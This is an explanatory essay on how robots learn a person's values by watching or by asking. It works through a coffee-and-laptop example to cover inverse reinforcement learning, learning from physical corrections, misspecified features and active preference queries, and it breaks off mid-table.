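# Active and Passive Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction, and the Role of Robot Explanations

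## What does it mean for a robot to learn a person's values by asking or by watching?

Human-robot interaction is the study of how people and robots work together. Within it, value alignment is the problem of getting a robot to act on what the person beside it cares about, when the person knows what that is and the robot does not. Engineers cannot build these values in at the factory, because two people who ask for the same job often want it done differently. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the problem as a game between one human and one robot. Both are rewarded according to the human's reward function, but the robot starts without knowing that function and has to learn about it to do well.

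In passive value alignment, a robot watches a person and infers their values from behaviour it did not set out to elicit. In active value alignment, the robot asks by choosing something to present to the person, such as a pair of options, so that the response reveals their values. Many working systems do something in between. Any of these robots may also explain itself while it learns, and its explanations can change what the person teaches it.

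### Values as trade-offs

Researchers who build robots usually use "values" to mean how much a person cares about each aspect of a task when those aspects conflict, a narrower sense than honesty or fairness. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023), participants guided a simulated soldier through a town, searching buildings for gunmen. At each building, the participant could wait about 15 seconds for an armoured robot, or go in at once and lose 5 points of health if a gunman was inside. The experiment represented a participant's values as a weight on health and a weight on time, which add up to one, so a single number is enough to describe them.

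Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, instead used four percentages, which set the importance of saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting resources. They gave each participant a set of percentages as the mission for the game, whereas Bhat and Shi let people use their own trade-off. Yuan and colleagues could therefore check the robots' estimate against a known truth, which Bhat and Shi could not. But recovering assigned percentages does not show that a robot can recover people's own unwritten values, which may be vaguer and may change.

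Task values can still involve moral questions, such as how much risk to a soldier is worth taking to save 15 seconds. In the robot's model, though, the answer is a weight like any other, which represents how much the person cares but not why.

Outside robotics, the term "value alignment" is used more broadly. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed the computer-science literature up to November 2023. Their search returned 734 papers. After screening these and following up bibliographies, they coded the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of 172 papers, then coded 85 of those in full. Some papers did not define value alignment, and the definitions in the rest were diverse and often shallow. Some researchers treat alignment as coordinating objective functions, which means matching the machine's scoring rule to the person's.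 McKinlay and colleagues think this approach probably comes from the 2016 game. Other researchers concentrate on how social norms relate to values, or state a broad goal with little direction on how to reach it.

The review defines alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents. The process must put abstract values into practice in varied settings, within the cognitive limits of both sides, while balancing the conflicting demands of different groups. This is much broader than a robot learning weights for a task. Such robots belong to the objective-function strand, which the review covers only in part because the reviewers excluded papers that used "values" in a sense that was not social or ethical. One person also did all the coding, so the six themes depend on that person's judgement. Still, the definition applies well to robots in two ways. Alignment continues for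 as long as the person and robot work together, and the person has limits too, since someone guiding an arm around a cluttered kitchen cannot attend to everything at once.

### A cup of coffee and a laptop

Researchers in this field often use the example of a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee across a table that has a laptop on it. In *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the person pushes the arm further from the laptop. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses the same scene, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

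A state describes the scene at one moment, giving the positions of the arm, the cup and the laptop. A path, or trajectory, is a sequence of states. A feature is a measurable aspect of the robot's behaviour that a program can compute from the states. In the simulated coffee scene that Merker and colleagues built, each path has 21 recorded points, and four features matter to the task: the distance to the laptop, the distance to the person, the height above the table, and how upright the cup stays. The scene also contains an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, which the simulated person does not care about.

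The example uses two features. Time is how long the trip takes, and closeness is how near the cup passes to the laptop. Path A is short and runs close to the laptop, so it has time 1 and closeness 1. Path B takes a longer route that avoids the laptop, so it has time 2 and closeness 0.

A reward function is a rule that scores the robot's behaviour. Nearly all the work on this subject starts from a weighted sum of the features:

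R(path) = (weight on time × time) + (weight on closeness × closeness)

In the usual notation this is R(ξ) = w · φ(ξ), where ξ is the path, φ(ξ) is the list of its feature totals and w is the list of weights. The weights are the person's values. Here they are negative or zero, because more time or closeness never makes a path better. Person L, who worries about the laptop, has weights of −1 on time and −3 on closeness. Person N has −1 on time and 0 on closeness.

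| | Time | Closeness | Score for L | Score for N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A (short, close) | 1 | 1 | −1 − 3 = −4 | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| Path B (long, clear) | 2 | 0 | −2 + 0 = −2 | −2 + 0 = −2 |

L is better off with path B and N with path A. They dislike waiting equally, so a robot that learned only that each person is in a hurry would choose path A for both, which would serve L badly.

The ratio of the two weights determines which path a person prefers. With time at −1, anyone whose weight on closeness is below −1 prefers path B, and anyone above it prefers path A. Someone at −1.1 makes the same choice as L, though they care about the laptop far less. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change how the paths rank, so researchers can fix the scale. Merker and colleagues limit the weight vector to a length of at most 1. Dividing L's weights by √10 gives roughly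 −0.32 and −0.95, which meets that limit, and L still prefers path B.

The weighted sum penalizes each unit of closeness equally in every situation, but real preferences can be conditional. One test scene in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) has a laptop that the robot should avoid when it carries an open cup and may ignore when the cup is closed. A linear reward can express this only if someone builds the condition into the feature itself. The problem is worse when a feature is missing from the robot's list, because then no setting of the weights can express what L wants. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) tested this case by withholding the laptop, table or cup feature from a real robot arm, and its method learned better than two existing ones. The teacher was a simulated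 human who knew the correct reward, however, so the result is better evidence about the algorithm than about teaching by real people.

### Who chooses the evidence

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats every kind of human response as a choice from a set of options. In a demonstration, where a person performs the task or guides the robot through it, the options are all the paths the person could have taken. In a comparison, they are the two paths the robot shows the person. Whether learning is passive or active depends on who arranged the options and whether they did so in order to learn. If L always works at a table with no laptop on it, a robot that only watches could spend a year without learning how much closeness to a laptop matters to L, whereas a robot that can ask would have L choose between paths A and B on the first morning.

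Recorded demonstrations are the clearest case of passive learning. The robot receives a file of L carrying coffee, and L or whoever set up the recording determined everything in it. The standard technique is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Yuan and colleagues describe IRL from prerecorded expert demonstrations as "an offline passive learning setting" and contrast it with their own robots, which learn during the task.

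Live observation is also passive, though less purely so. *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, a Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute thesis, argues that a robot can align itself with a person during a task by observing what they naturally do in pursuit of their goals. But the robot's presence can unintentionally affect the behavior it observes. For example, if its arm happens to block the long way round, L may carry the cup past the laptop after all.

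Physical corrections are a step further from passive towards active learning. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) describes them as the forces and torques with which a person pushes, twists and guides a robot that is doing the task wrongly. Suppose the robot starts with N's weights and sets off along path A, and L shoves the arm towards path B. L chose when and how hard to push, as in passive learning, but would not have pushed if the robot had not taken path A. The robot took that path because it scored well, not to learn from L's reaction. The robot then learns from the difference between the two paths. In the coffee example in *Optimal Transport for Correctional Learning* (2023), corrections that move the cup further from the laptop raise the weight on keeping a distance from it.

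Accept-or-reject proposals have the form of queries, a query being anything the robot puts to a person in order to learn. They are still a mixed case because of how the robot chooses them. The robots in Yuan and colleagues' Scout Exploration Game propose the plan that looks best under their current estimate of the person's values, even when another proposal would teach them more. A robot that had N's weights as its estimate would propose path A to L and learn from L's refusal. A robot that already had the right ranking would keep proposing path B, L would keep accepting, and the robot would never find out whether L's weight on closeness was −3 or −1.1.

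Acceptances can also be weak evidence because a person may follow a recommendation out of trust in the robot. Bhat and Shi assume that a person follows the robot's recommendation with a probability equal to their trust in it, and otherwise decides for themselves. At a trust level of 0.8, someone who would have picked the recommended action 90% of the time unaided follows the advice 98% of the time, and someone who would have picked it only 10% of the time still follows it 82% of the time. An acceptance therefore does little to distinguish these two people, but a refusal is more informative because it is nine times as likely from the second person (18% against 2%).

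In the standard form of active learning, the robot shows two paths and the person picks one. How active this is depends on how the robot selects the pair. If both paths stay well clear of the laptop, the person's choice reveals nothing about how close the robot should come to it. A robot that selects pairs at random asks questions but leaves the choice of evidence to chance. A fully active robot selects the pair with the greatest information gain, meaning the pair for which it expects the person's answer to reduce its uncertainty the most.

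Requested demonstrations mix active and passive learning in a different way. The robot requests a behaviour, perhaps carrying a cup past a laptop, and the person decides how to perform it. This is mostly active if the test is who chooses the evidence, since the robot chose which gap in its knowledge to fill. Because the two roles are mixed, the terminology is unsettled. Merker and colleagues write of "passively" requesting demonstrations, because the person has to do the work of producing useful behaviour.

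That disagreement over a word is typical. Researchers seem to rarely use the compound labels "active value alignment" and "passive value alignment", and more often write "passive learning" and "active learning", or "active preference learning" for comparisons. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) makes a similar distinction between "offline demonstrations or online queries". Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, use "passive" far more broadly, for any agent that takes guidance from a person without modelling how its own actions change that person's trust and expectations. By their definition, a robot that asks excellent questions can still be passive. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, relay a further division, between explicit feedback, which a person gives consciously, and implicit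 feedback such as a facial expression. This doesn't match the division between asking and watching, because L may record a demonstration in order to teach, while the robot that learns from the recording only watches.

### What a robot can explain

Information can also flow from the robot to the person. An explanation is any message, in words, on a display or through motion, that tells a person what the robot plans, what it has learned or what it is unsure of. A robot explains its plan when it tells L that it will take path A because it is quicker. It explains its learned values when it reports the weights it has learned. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) argues that people who can see the gaps in a robot's understanding will teach it more efficiently. A robot explains its uncertainty when it names the features whose weights it cannot yet determine.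 Merker and colleagues' robot, for example, says it is "uncertain about how to handle" certain features and asks the person to focus on those.

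## How does a robot infer values by watching, and what does watching leave open?

A robot that watches L carry coffee sees the path and must infer the weights behind it. This is called inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a designer writes the reward function and a program searches for behaviour that scores well.

Inferring values from behaviour requires an assumption about how people turn values into behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) traces how that assumption changed. In the earliest papers on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), from 2000 and 2004, researchers looked for the reward function under which the person's behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin, which leaves little room for mistakes. Most researchers have since moved to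 noisily rational choice, also called Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people choose better options more often, though not always.

### From one trip to a belief

Under noisily rational choice, the probability that a person takes a path depends on its score and on the scores of the other paths open to them:

P(ξ) = exp(β · R(ξ)) / Σ exp(β · R(ξ′))

Here ξ is the path the person took, and the sum covers every path they could have taken. The function exp raises e (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets, so a higher score always gives a larger positive number. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one.

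β is the rationality parameter. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses costs in place of rewards. In its model, a β of 0 represents someone who acts at random, and an infinite β represents someone who never errs.

Suppose the robot knows that a person has either L's weights or N's, thinks the two equally likely, and sets β to 1. The person takes path B, the long way round. Under L's weights, paths A and B score −4 and −2, so the probability of path B is e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁴), or 0.88. Under N's weights, the scores are −1 and −2, so the probability is e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻¹), or 0.27. To apply Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies its starting belief in each set of weights by the probability of path B under those weights, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

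| | L's weights | N's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the trip | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of taking path B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Product | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Belief after the trip | 0.77 | 0.23 |

A second trip along path B raises the robot's belief in L to 0.91, and a third raises it to 0.97. Real robots usually either spread their belief over a continuous range of weights or keep only the most likely set, but the reasoning is the same.

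The robot's inference depends heavily on β. At 0.1, the robot expects nearly random behaviour, and one trip along path B raises its belief in L only from 0.50 to 0.54. At 5, the same trip raises it to 0.99, but the robot also overreacts to mistakes. If L absent-mindedly takes path A on the first trip, a robot with β at 1 lowers its belief in L to 0.14, which is a reasonable response to one odd observation. A robot with β at 5 lowers it to less than 1 in 20,000 and then plans for N with near certainty.

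β also multiplies the weights, and behaviour reveals only the product. Someone with L's weights and a β of 1 acts exactly like someone with half those weights and a β of 2. A careless person with strong preferences and a careful person with mild ones therefore leave the same record. Researchers typically deal with this by fixing β in advance.

Without the laptop on the table, closeness is 0 on both paths, so the paths score −1 and −2 for both L and N. Both people take path B with probability 0.27, so the robot's belief stays at 0.50 however many trips it watches.

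### Whole paths

A real arm can take infinitely many paths, and the sum in the formula has to cover all of them. Maximum-entropy IRL (2008) applies noisily rational choice to whole paths. Of all the probability distributions over paths that match the person's average feature totals, it uses the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out, so it adds no further assumption about what the person will do.

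The program then adjusts the weights until the demonstrations come out as probable as possible. With a weighted sum of features and β at 1, each adjustment is proportional to a simple difference:

change in weights ∝ (feature totals the person produced) − (feature totals the current weights predict)

The adjusting stops when the two match. Since no program can add up infinitely many paths, *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) estimates the sum from a sample of paths, as earlier work did.

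In the coffee example, the program starts with N's weights, −1 on time and 0 on closeness. Under these weights, the probability of path A is 0.73 and that of path B is 0.27, so the expected time is 1.27 and the expected closeness is 0.73. L takes path B, which has time 2 and closeness 0. The observed values minus the expected ones are +0.73 for time and −0.73 for closeness. Applying the rule with one full-sized step changes the weights to −0.27 on time and −0.73 on closeness, which raises the probability of path B from 0.27 to 0.61.

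The weight on closeness has moved the right way, but the weight on time has also moved towards zero, although L dislikes waiting as much as before. This happens because path B is both longer and further from the laptop, so the rule adjusts both weights when L chooses it. Suppose L makes many more trips, taking path B on 88% of them, and the program never lets a weight rise above zero. The fitted weights are then 0 on time and −2 on closeness. Path A scores −2 and path B scores 0, which again gives path B a probability of 0.88. The fitted weights match how often L chooses each path, even though they are wrong.

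### Pushes

The same problem is worse with physical corrections, because a robot often has to act on a single push. Robots traditionally treated a push as a disturbance. The arm gave way, then returned to its planned path when the person let go. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argued that people push on purpose, so a push is evidence that the robot's objective is wrong.

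Their method turns a push into a pair of paths. It takes the path the robot was following and bends the rest of it smoothly in the direction of the push, and treats the bent version as the path the person wanted. It then assumes that the person is noisily rational, preferring paths that score well but also disliking effort. After some approximations the effort term drops out, because it does not depend on the weights, and this update remains:

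new weights = old weights + α × (features of the wanted path − features of the robot's path)

The number α sets how far one push moves the weights. The robot replans immediately and finishes the current task with the new weights. In principle, a robot with this objective should sometimes act just to see how the person reacts. Bajcsy and colleagues used an approximation in which the robot never tries to gather information, so it is a passive learner by design.

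Ten people from the UC Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds, tested the method. A robot arm carried a cup and made one mistake in each task: it tilted the cup, held it too high above the table, or moved it over a laptop. The researchers showed participants the intended path and asked them to get the arm to follow it with as little pushing as possible. Participants did each task twice with the learning arm and twice with an arm that gave way when pushed and then went back to its plan. The learning arm took less force and contact time to correct, and it ended up closer to the intended behaviour (p < 0.0001 for each). On a seven-point scale, participants rated how well the learning arm understood them at 5.1, against 1.7 for the other arm.

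Participants did not find the learning arm any easier to predict. They rated their ability to anticipate how the arm would respond at 4.7 for the learning arm and 4.9 for the other. One participant said that after a hard push the arm seemed to "fall into another mode". So the arm could learn what people wanted even if they could not follow what it was learning.

The experiment compared an arm that learned from pushes with one that could not learn, so it shows that learning from pushes beats ignoring them. It is weaker evidence about values, because the participants were enforcing an objective the researchers had chosen and the arm could adjust only two features, its speed and the one the task was about. Bajcsy and colleagues note that real tasks have more features, so the robot would have to work out which one the person meant.

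In the coffee example, even two features are enough to cause a problem. The robot starts with N's weights on path A, and L pushes it onto path B. The push adds 1 to time and subtracts 1 from closeness. With α at 1, the new weights are 0 on time and −1 on closeness. The robot now avoids the laptop, as L wanted, but it also infers that L doesn't mind waiting. When the laptop is elsewhere, the robot no longer prefers the short route.

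A robot that tracks more features can draw more wrong lessons from a correction. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* points out that when a person drags an arm away from a laptop, the drag also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens the path and changes the arm's posture. One remedy, from a 2018 follow-up by Bajcsy and colleagues, is to update only the feature that the push changed most. If L's shove cleared the laptop and added a fifth of a unit of time, the robot would change its weight on closeness and leave its weight on time unchanged. This reduced unintended learning, but it must fail when a person means to correct two things at once or when the feature they care about is not the one that changed most.

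The other remedy is to keep the robot's motion fixed and let the person rearrange the scene until the motion is acceptable. If L slides the laptop out of the way, the arm's posture and path length stay the same, so the change can only reflect a preference about the laptop. In one test, a cup that didn't matter stood beside the laptop. Models given traces in which the arm moved all marked the area where the laptop and cup had first stood, and none identified the laptop as the object to avoid. When the laptop moved instead, a model with hand-built relations between the gripper and each object came close to the right answer, while two more flexible models marked too wide an area. The researchers produced all the traces themselves, so nobody yet knows whether ordinary users would think to move the laptop.

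The timing of a push is informative too, since L watched the arm for several seconds before stepping in. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, examined 876 corrections that 120 people made while supervising a robot arm that picked up and placed objects. One model learned from how people corrected the robot, assuming that each point on the corrected path was better than the matching point on the planned one. Another learned from when they corrected it, assuming that people judged the robot's behaviour to be getting steadily worse until they intervened.

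The how-model predicted well where the person wanted the object to go. The when-model was better at predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of about 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.18 for the how-model, in the tests used for the comparison. Both worked about as well on corrections from people whose data was not used in training, except that the how-model's forecasts were somewhat worse. A combined model did well at both tasks.

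When Wang and Fitzgerald used a weighted sum of features in place of a small neural network, the how-model's guesses about the goal were far worse. Their divergence from the right answer was 1.57, compared with 0.07 for the network, where 0 is perfect. A model that transfers this easily to new people has probably captured what people share about a pick-and-place task. That is useful for predicting when someone will intervene but would not distinguish L from N. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned values to control a robot.

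### Signals people do not choose to send

A push is deliberate, but robots can also learn from involuntary signals. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used error-related potentials, which are electrical responses that the brain produces when a person notices a mistake. Electrodes on the scalp can detect them.

A small neural network learned to estimate, from two-second stretches of recording, the probability that the person had just seen an error. The researchers used one minus that probability as a reward, added to task rewards for success and for avoiding collisions. They then trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and place it among obstacles. For comparison, they trained arms with the task rewards alone and arms with extra hand-designed rewards for staying near an ideal path.

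In the last third of training, the arms with the brain signal succeeded in 39% of attempts, those with hand-made rewards in 54%, and those with only the task rewards in none. Kim and colleagues call the first two results comparable. Success rates varied so widely between runs (standard deviations of 39 and 45 percentage points) that the experiment provides little evidence about the gap between the two, but the gain over the task rewards alone is clear. The signal helped even though the network was only modestly accurate for some people.

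This is some distance from learning a person's values. The recordings came from an existing dataset of 12 people watching a different robot, and the researchers replayed them to the simulated arm, so nobody was reacting to that arm. The researchers also set the ideal path in advance, rather than using one that any of the 12 preferred. The method is not IRL either, because it uses the decoded signal directly as the reward instead of inferring weights from it. A robot that did try to infer weights would learn less from this signal than from a push. If L's brain registers an error as the cup passes the laptop, the robot learns that something was wrong, but not whether it was the distance, the speed or the tilt of the cup.

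### When several sets of values fit

The fitting example ended at a weight of 0 on time and −2 on closeness. A person with those weights, T, doesn't care about time and dislikes cups near laptops, while L is in a hurry and dislikes them more. On a table with a laptop, both take path B 88% of the time, so a robot could not tell them apart however long it watched them there.

L and T behave differently when the laptop is removed. L takes the short path 73% of the time, while T, who sees no difference between the paths, takes it half the time. Watching with the table empty therefore helps the robot tell L from T, although it didn't help tell L from N. Whether an observation is informative depends on which possibilities the robot still has to distinguish.

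Armstrong and Mindermann summarize a general version of this point that Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh made in 2016. Some ambiguity is harmless, such as the overall scale of the weights or a constant added to every score. The robot can resolve the rest if it can watch a person behave optimally across a class of environments with every possible dynamics.

That answer works in theory, but a robot that only watches cannot arrange its environments, and a home or workplace may never supply the ones that matter. Merker and colleagues give the example of obstacles at the edge of the workspace. If a feature rarely varies or rarely appears, the robot cannot learn its weight from the demonstrations. The same happens when the person is too busy to attend to the feature.

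### Adding words to demonstrations

A short instruction from L could resolve much of this ambiguity. Masked IRL pairs each demonstration with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". The rationale is that a demonstration shows how to do the task but not what matters in it, and language can supply that information.

Hwang and colleagues used a neural network as their robot's reward function, with no hand-picked features. The network reads 19 numbers that give the position and orientation of the gripper and the positions of the person, laptop and table. A network like this can easily fit coincidences. From one demonstration that curves round a laptop, it could learn to reward avoiding the laptop, staying near the person, both, or simply moving in curves.

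To prevent this, a large language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, and marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant or irrelevant. For "Stay away from the laptop", it should keep the gripper and laptop positions and discard the rest. These marks form the mask. During training, the program teaches the network to ignore the irrelevant numbers by adding random noise to one of them at a time and penalizing the network if its reward changes. This masking penalty is weighted and added to the ordinary IRL penalty for making the demonstrations improbable.

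Hwang and colleagues tried deleting the irrelevant numbers, which is simpler than the noise penalty. Deletion worked when the masks were perfect but did badly when the language model wrote them, because a mistake in the mask permanently removed a number the network needed. The noise penalty only discourages the network from using a number, so demonstrations can still outweigh a mistake.

Instructions can also be vague. If a person says only "Stay away", the method gives the language model the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and asks which instruction would explain the difference. If the demonstration swings wide of the table, the person probably means to stay away from the table. In tests on six preferences, the model's candidate instructions included the right one 76.4% of the time. With vague instructions, only 53% of the numbers it marked as relevant were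 relevant. Clarifying the instructions first raised this to 71%, and instructions that were clear from the start gave 79%.

The main simulated experiment drew on 242 possible preferences, each of which weighted five features (such as distance to the laptop and the angle of the mug) at +1, −1 or 0. A reward function's score was how often it picked the better of two new paths. Masked IRL matched or beat a version that received the instruction but no mask, which needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well. Two experts also guided a real arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. Relative to the best available path, the paths Masked IRL then chose lost 44.8% less reward than those chosen by the version without masks, and 59.4% less when the masks were perfect.

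These are good results for learning which features matter and in which direction, but they reveal little about trade-offs. Every relevant feature in the simulated preferences had a weight of the same size, so the experiment could not test whether the method can tell a weight of −3 from one of −1.1. The instruction "Stay away from the laptop" doesn't distinguish them either, since both L and the milder person at −1.1 could say it. The strength of the preference still has to be inferred from the demonstrations, with all the limits above. Someone also has to supply the words, and the experts in the real-robot test were following preferences they had been told to show.

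### When people err in a pattern

So far the mistakes have been random, and random mistakes average out. Armstrong and Mindermann are concerned with mistakes that don't.

Suppose L sits low at the table, where the short path seems to clear the laptop comfortably but actually passes close to it. L therefore keeps choosing path A. The robot's measurements are correct, and it calculates that N is about six times as likely as L to choose path A. Each trip makes the robot more certain of the wrong answer, multiplying the odds in favour of N by about six. After three trips, the odds are 230 to 1.

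Armstrong and Mindermann prove the stronger, general result that for any behaviour and any reward function, some "planner" connects the two. A planner is whatever turns a person's values into behaviour, including their biases and slips. The result holds because the planner can be a rule that produces the behaviour whatever the values are. Someone who always takes path B could therefore be a good chooser with L's weights. They could also have the opposite weights, liking delay and cups near laptops, and reliably choose the worst path by those weights. Or they could have no preferences and take path B out of habit. Watching can't rule out any of these, even if the robot sees everything the person would ever do. A robot that picks the wrong explanation can do great harm, because its behaviour is at least half as bad as the worst possible under some of the reward functions left open.

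Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a robot can't rule out the last two explanations, silly as they seem, by choosing the simplest one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce an explanation. The explanation from habit only has to describe the behaviour, so it is among the shortest. The one with reversed values adds two minus signs to the sensible explanation, so it is barely longer than that. The sensible explanation is itself long because it has to specify how biased the person is and in which situations. This last claim rests on what psychologists know about human bias, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. The other claims hold for any reasonable programming language, though nobody has made "reasonable" precise.

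A robot carrying coffee will not conclude that L secretly likes spills, because the noisily rational formula does not allow a negative β, which would describe a person who tends to choose the path they value least. Researchers assume that β is positive because they think people mostly try to get what they want, not because they learned it from observing L. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption and conclude that some such assumption is unavoidable, though they accept that current IRL methods do well on many well-specified problems.

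The robot therefore needs further assumptions, and the question is which ones to add. Some researchers have built particular biases into the model, such as short-sighted planning or overvaluing immediate rewards, and inferred the bias and the preferences together. That works if they guess the right bias, but a model of time preference would not account for L's poor view of the table. Other work starts from a planner close to noisily rational and adapts it to the observed behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a promising first try. They also hope to use people's judgements of one another's mistakes, which often agree. For example, someone standing behind L would see at once that L had misjudged the distance. Asking L is less reliable than it sounds, because people have blind spots about their own biases and their stated values can change with the order of the questions.

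### Features the robot does not have

All of these methods search among weights on features the robot already has, or among functions of the inputs it already receives. Bobu and colleagues describe a person who wants a household robot to keep cups close to the table, but the robot has no feature for distance to the table. When the person pushes the arm down, the robot changes its weights on other features. Keeping probabilities for all the candidates doesn't help, because the robot only compares them with each other and doesn't check whether any of them is right.

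Bobu and colleagues infer β, which measures how rational the person appears, along with the weights instead of fixing it in advance. If the robot's features are adequate, some set of weights will make the person look fairly rational, but if a feature is missing, the person will look erratic under every set and the estimate of β will fall. They therefore treat a low β as a sign that the robot should have little confidence in its own model.

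A coffee robot that models time but not closeness assumes that people dislike waiting, with a weight of −1, and starts with even odds that β is 1 or 0. L then takes path B four times in a row. Each trip has a probability of 0.27 if β is 1 and 0.5 if β is 0, so the odds are now about 12 to 1 in favour of 0. If β is 0, every set of weights predicts the same behaviour, so L's trips give the robot no reason to change its weights. A robot with β fixed at 1 and free to change its weight on time would have concluded that L is in no hurry.

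*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) introduced the idea for physical corrections, and the 2020 paper extends it to demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can often explain a person's behavior fairly well with the wrong features. If the coffee robot also considers that L might enjoy long trips, that hypothesis explains path B very well, so β stays high and the robot confidently learns something false. The more hypotheses a robot can express, the more often this will happen. Only a lot of varied input can expose the error, because eventually no single wrong hypothesis fits all of it.

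Low confidence also doesn't reveal what is missing. In Feature Expansive Reward Learning, a 2021 method that the scene-editing work builds on, the person teaches the robot the new feature directly. The person moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from right above the laptop out to the side, and repeats this a few times. A neural network then learns a quantity that falls along each of these movements, and the robot adds it to its list of features. This takes far fewer movements than it would take full demonstrations. The robot has to ask for these movements, because L would never start a trip by holding a full cup of coffee over a laptop.

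## How does a robot choose what to ask?

A coffee robot that can ask L questions has far more of them available than L would ever sit through. Any two paths make a possible comparison, and most comparisons would teach the robot little. Methods for picking the useful ones go by the name of active reward learning, and most of them run the same loop:

1. The robot holds a belief about the person's weights, usually as a sample of candidate weight sets.
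2. It generates possible questions, such as pairs of paths.
3. It scores each question by how much it expects the answer to teach it.
4. It asks the question with the highest score.
5. It updates its belief with Bayes' rule, as it would after watching a trip.
6. It goes back to step 2, unless no remaining question is worth the trouble.

Steps 3 and 5 need a model of how people answer. The usual model is noisily rational choice, with only the two displayed paths in the sum. If the robot offers paths A and B and L answers "path B", the robot's belief in L's weights rises from 0.50 to 0.77, the same as after one observed trip.

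The robot looks only one question ahead because finding the best sequence of questions is NP-hard, which means no known method does it efficiently as the sequence grows. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a robot choosing one question at a time by the information-gain rule described below gathers at least 95% as much information as the best possible sequence if it asks three times as many questions. The proof assumes a finite list of questions and no sampling error.

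### Volume removal

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) set out a version of this loop that much later work built on. They used comparisons because people struggle to demonstrate some behaviours, such as aggressive driving or the motion of an arm with many joints, and struggle even more to score them numerically. Their program constructed pairs of paths for people to compare, using only paths the vehicle could physically follow. In a driving simulation, it found the right reward function faster than methods that didn't choose which questions to ask or didn't construct their own.

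Their scoring rule, volume removal, favours the question whose answer should eliminate the most belief. Before the robot rescales its belief, each candidate has lost some of its share, and the rule adds up the losses. When the two candidates are L and N and the answer is path B, the shares fall from 0.50 each to 0.44 and 0.13. They now total 0.57, so the answer has removed 0.43. The answer "path A" would remove 0.57. Weighting each loss by how likely the answer is gives an expected removal of 0.49. In general:

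volume removal = 1 − Σ (average probability of the answer)²

The sum runs over the possible answers, and the average runs over the candidate weights.

Bıyık and colleagues proved that this rule gives its highest possible score to a question that teaches the robot nothing. Suppose the robot shows L the same path twice and asks which is better. Each answer has probability 0.5 under every set of weights, so every candidate loses half its share whatever L says. The expected removal is therefore 0.50, the highest score any two-option question can get. But because all the candidates shrink by the same factor, the robot's belief is unchanged once it rescales them.

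In practice the programs rarely find that question, because the search tends to settle on another pair that is only locally best. Bıyık and colleagues conclude that volume removal works because the search is imperfect. Even so, the pairs it finds can be very hard to choose between. In their example, a robot is learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, and it considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. The question that splits this range most evenly is whether the person would prefer 4.9 or 5.1, a difference too small to feel.

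### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain, the expected reduction in the robot's uncertainty about the weights. Researchers measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits:

H = −Σ P × log₂ P

One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and a certain outcome has zero. The information gain of a question then works out as a difference between two entropies:

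information gain = H(answer) − average over the weights of H(answer, given the weights)

The first term is how unsure the robot is about what the person will say. The second is how unsure the robot would still be, on average, if it knew the person's weights, which is high when the person finds the question hard to answer. The best questions have answers that the robot can't predict but the person can easily give.

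Suppose the robot considers L and N equally likely and asks, "path A or path B?" It expects the answer to be path B with probability 0.57, so the first term, its uncertainty about the answer, is 0.98 bits. L would choose path B 88% of the time, which leaves 0.53 bits of uncertainty, and N would choose it 27% of the time, which leaves 0.84 bits. These average 0.68 bits, so the question provides an expected 0.30 bits of the 1 bit the robot needs to determine which of the two people it is working for.

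Two more paths show how the rules differ. Path C takes a very long detour around the laptop, with time 3 and closeness 0. Path D goes directly over the laptop, with time 1 and closeness 2.

| Question | L picks the first option | N picks the first option | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 12% | 73% | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| D or C | 2% | 88% | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| B or C | 73% | 73% | 0.39 | 0 |
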